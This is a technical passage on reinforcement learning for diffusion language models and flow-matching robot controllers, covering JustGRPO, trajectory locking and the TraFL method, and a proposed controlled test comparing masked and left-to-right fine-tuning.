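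The order in which a model generates tokens also matters. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) describes JustGRPO, which makes a diffusion language model generate tokens from left to right during training. Standard GRPO then applies directly, and the model can still fill in several tokens at once when answering users. So the probability of a text isn't always easy to compute, but changing the order of generation can make it so.

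Ahmadi and colleagues also identify a problem they call trajectory locking. Many sequences of denoising steps can lead to the same correct answer, and all of them receive the same reward. If the model happens to sample one sequence slightly more often, reinforcement learning makes that sequence even more likely. Eventually the model may lose other sequences that would have led to different correct answers. Their method, TraFL, keeps the model close to a reward-weighted version of the original one. Of the three methods they evaluated, only TraFL improved on LLaDA in every mathematics and coding test.

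Filtering might reduce this problem, because the ordinary loss masks the finished answer at random, regardless of the order in which the model filled it in. Filtering could still make the answers less varied, as it does in token-by-token models. No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a diffusion language model only on answers selected by a learned reward model.

There is also little evidence on whether preference training improves other abilities of these models. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) reports that preference optimization brought only limited gains on general tasks and lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

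Robot controllers that generate movements by flow matching also don't directly provide the probability of a movement. *π-StepNFT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided computing this probability and raised one controller's success rate from 57.6% to 92.0% by learning from both successful and failed attempts.

### What a controlled test would need

A diffusion language model would allow a fairly clean test of the training process. A developer could sample answers from it once, filter them with one reward model, and fine-tune two copies on the selected answers. One copy would learn with random masking and the other from left to right. The medium, reward, samples and starting network would be the same, so any difference between the copies would come from the training order and the loss that goes with it.

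The effect of the medium is harder to isolate, because changing the medium normally changes the reward too: a reward model for chat can't rate an image, nor can CLIP rate a chat reply. A single vision-language model could judge both, but it might make more mistakes about images than about text.
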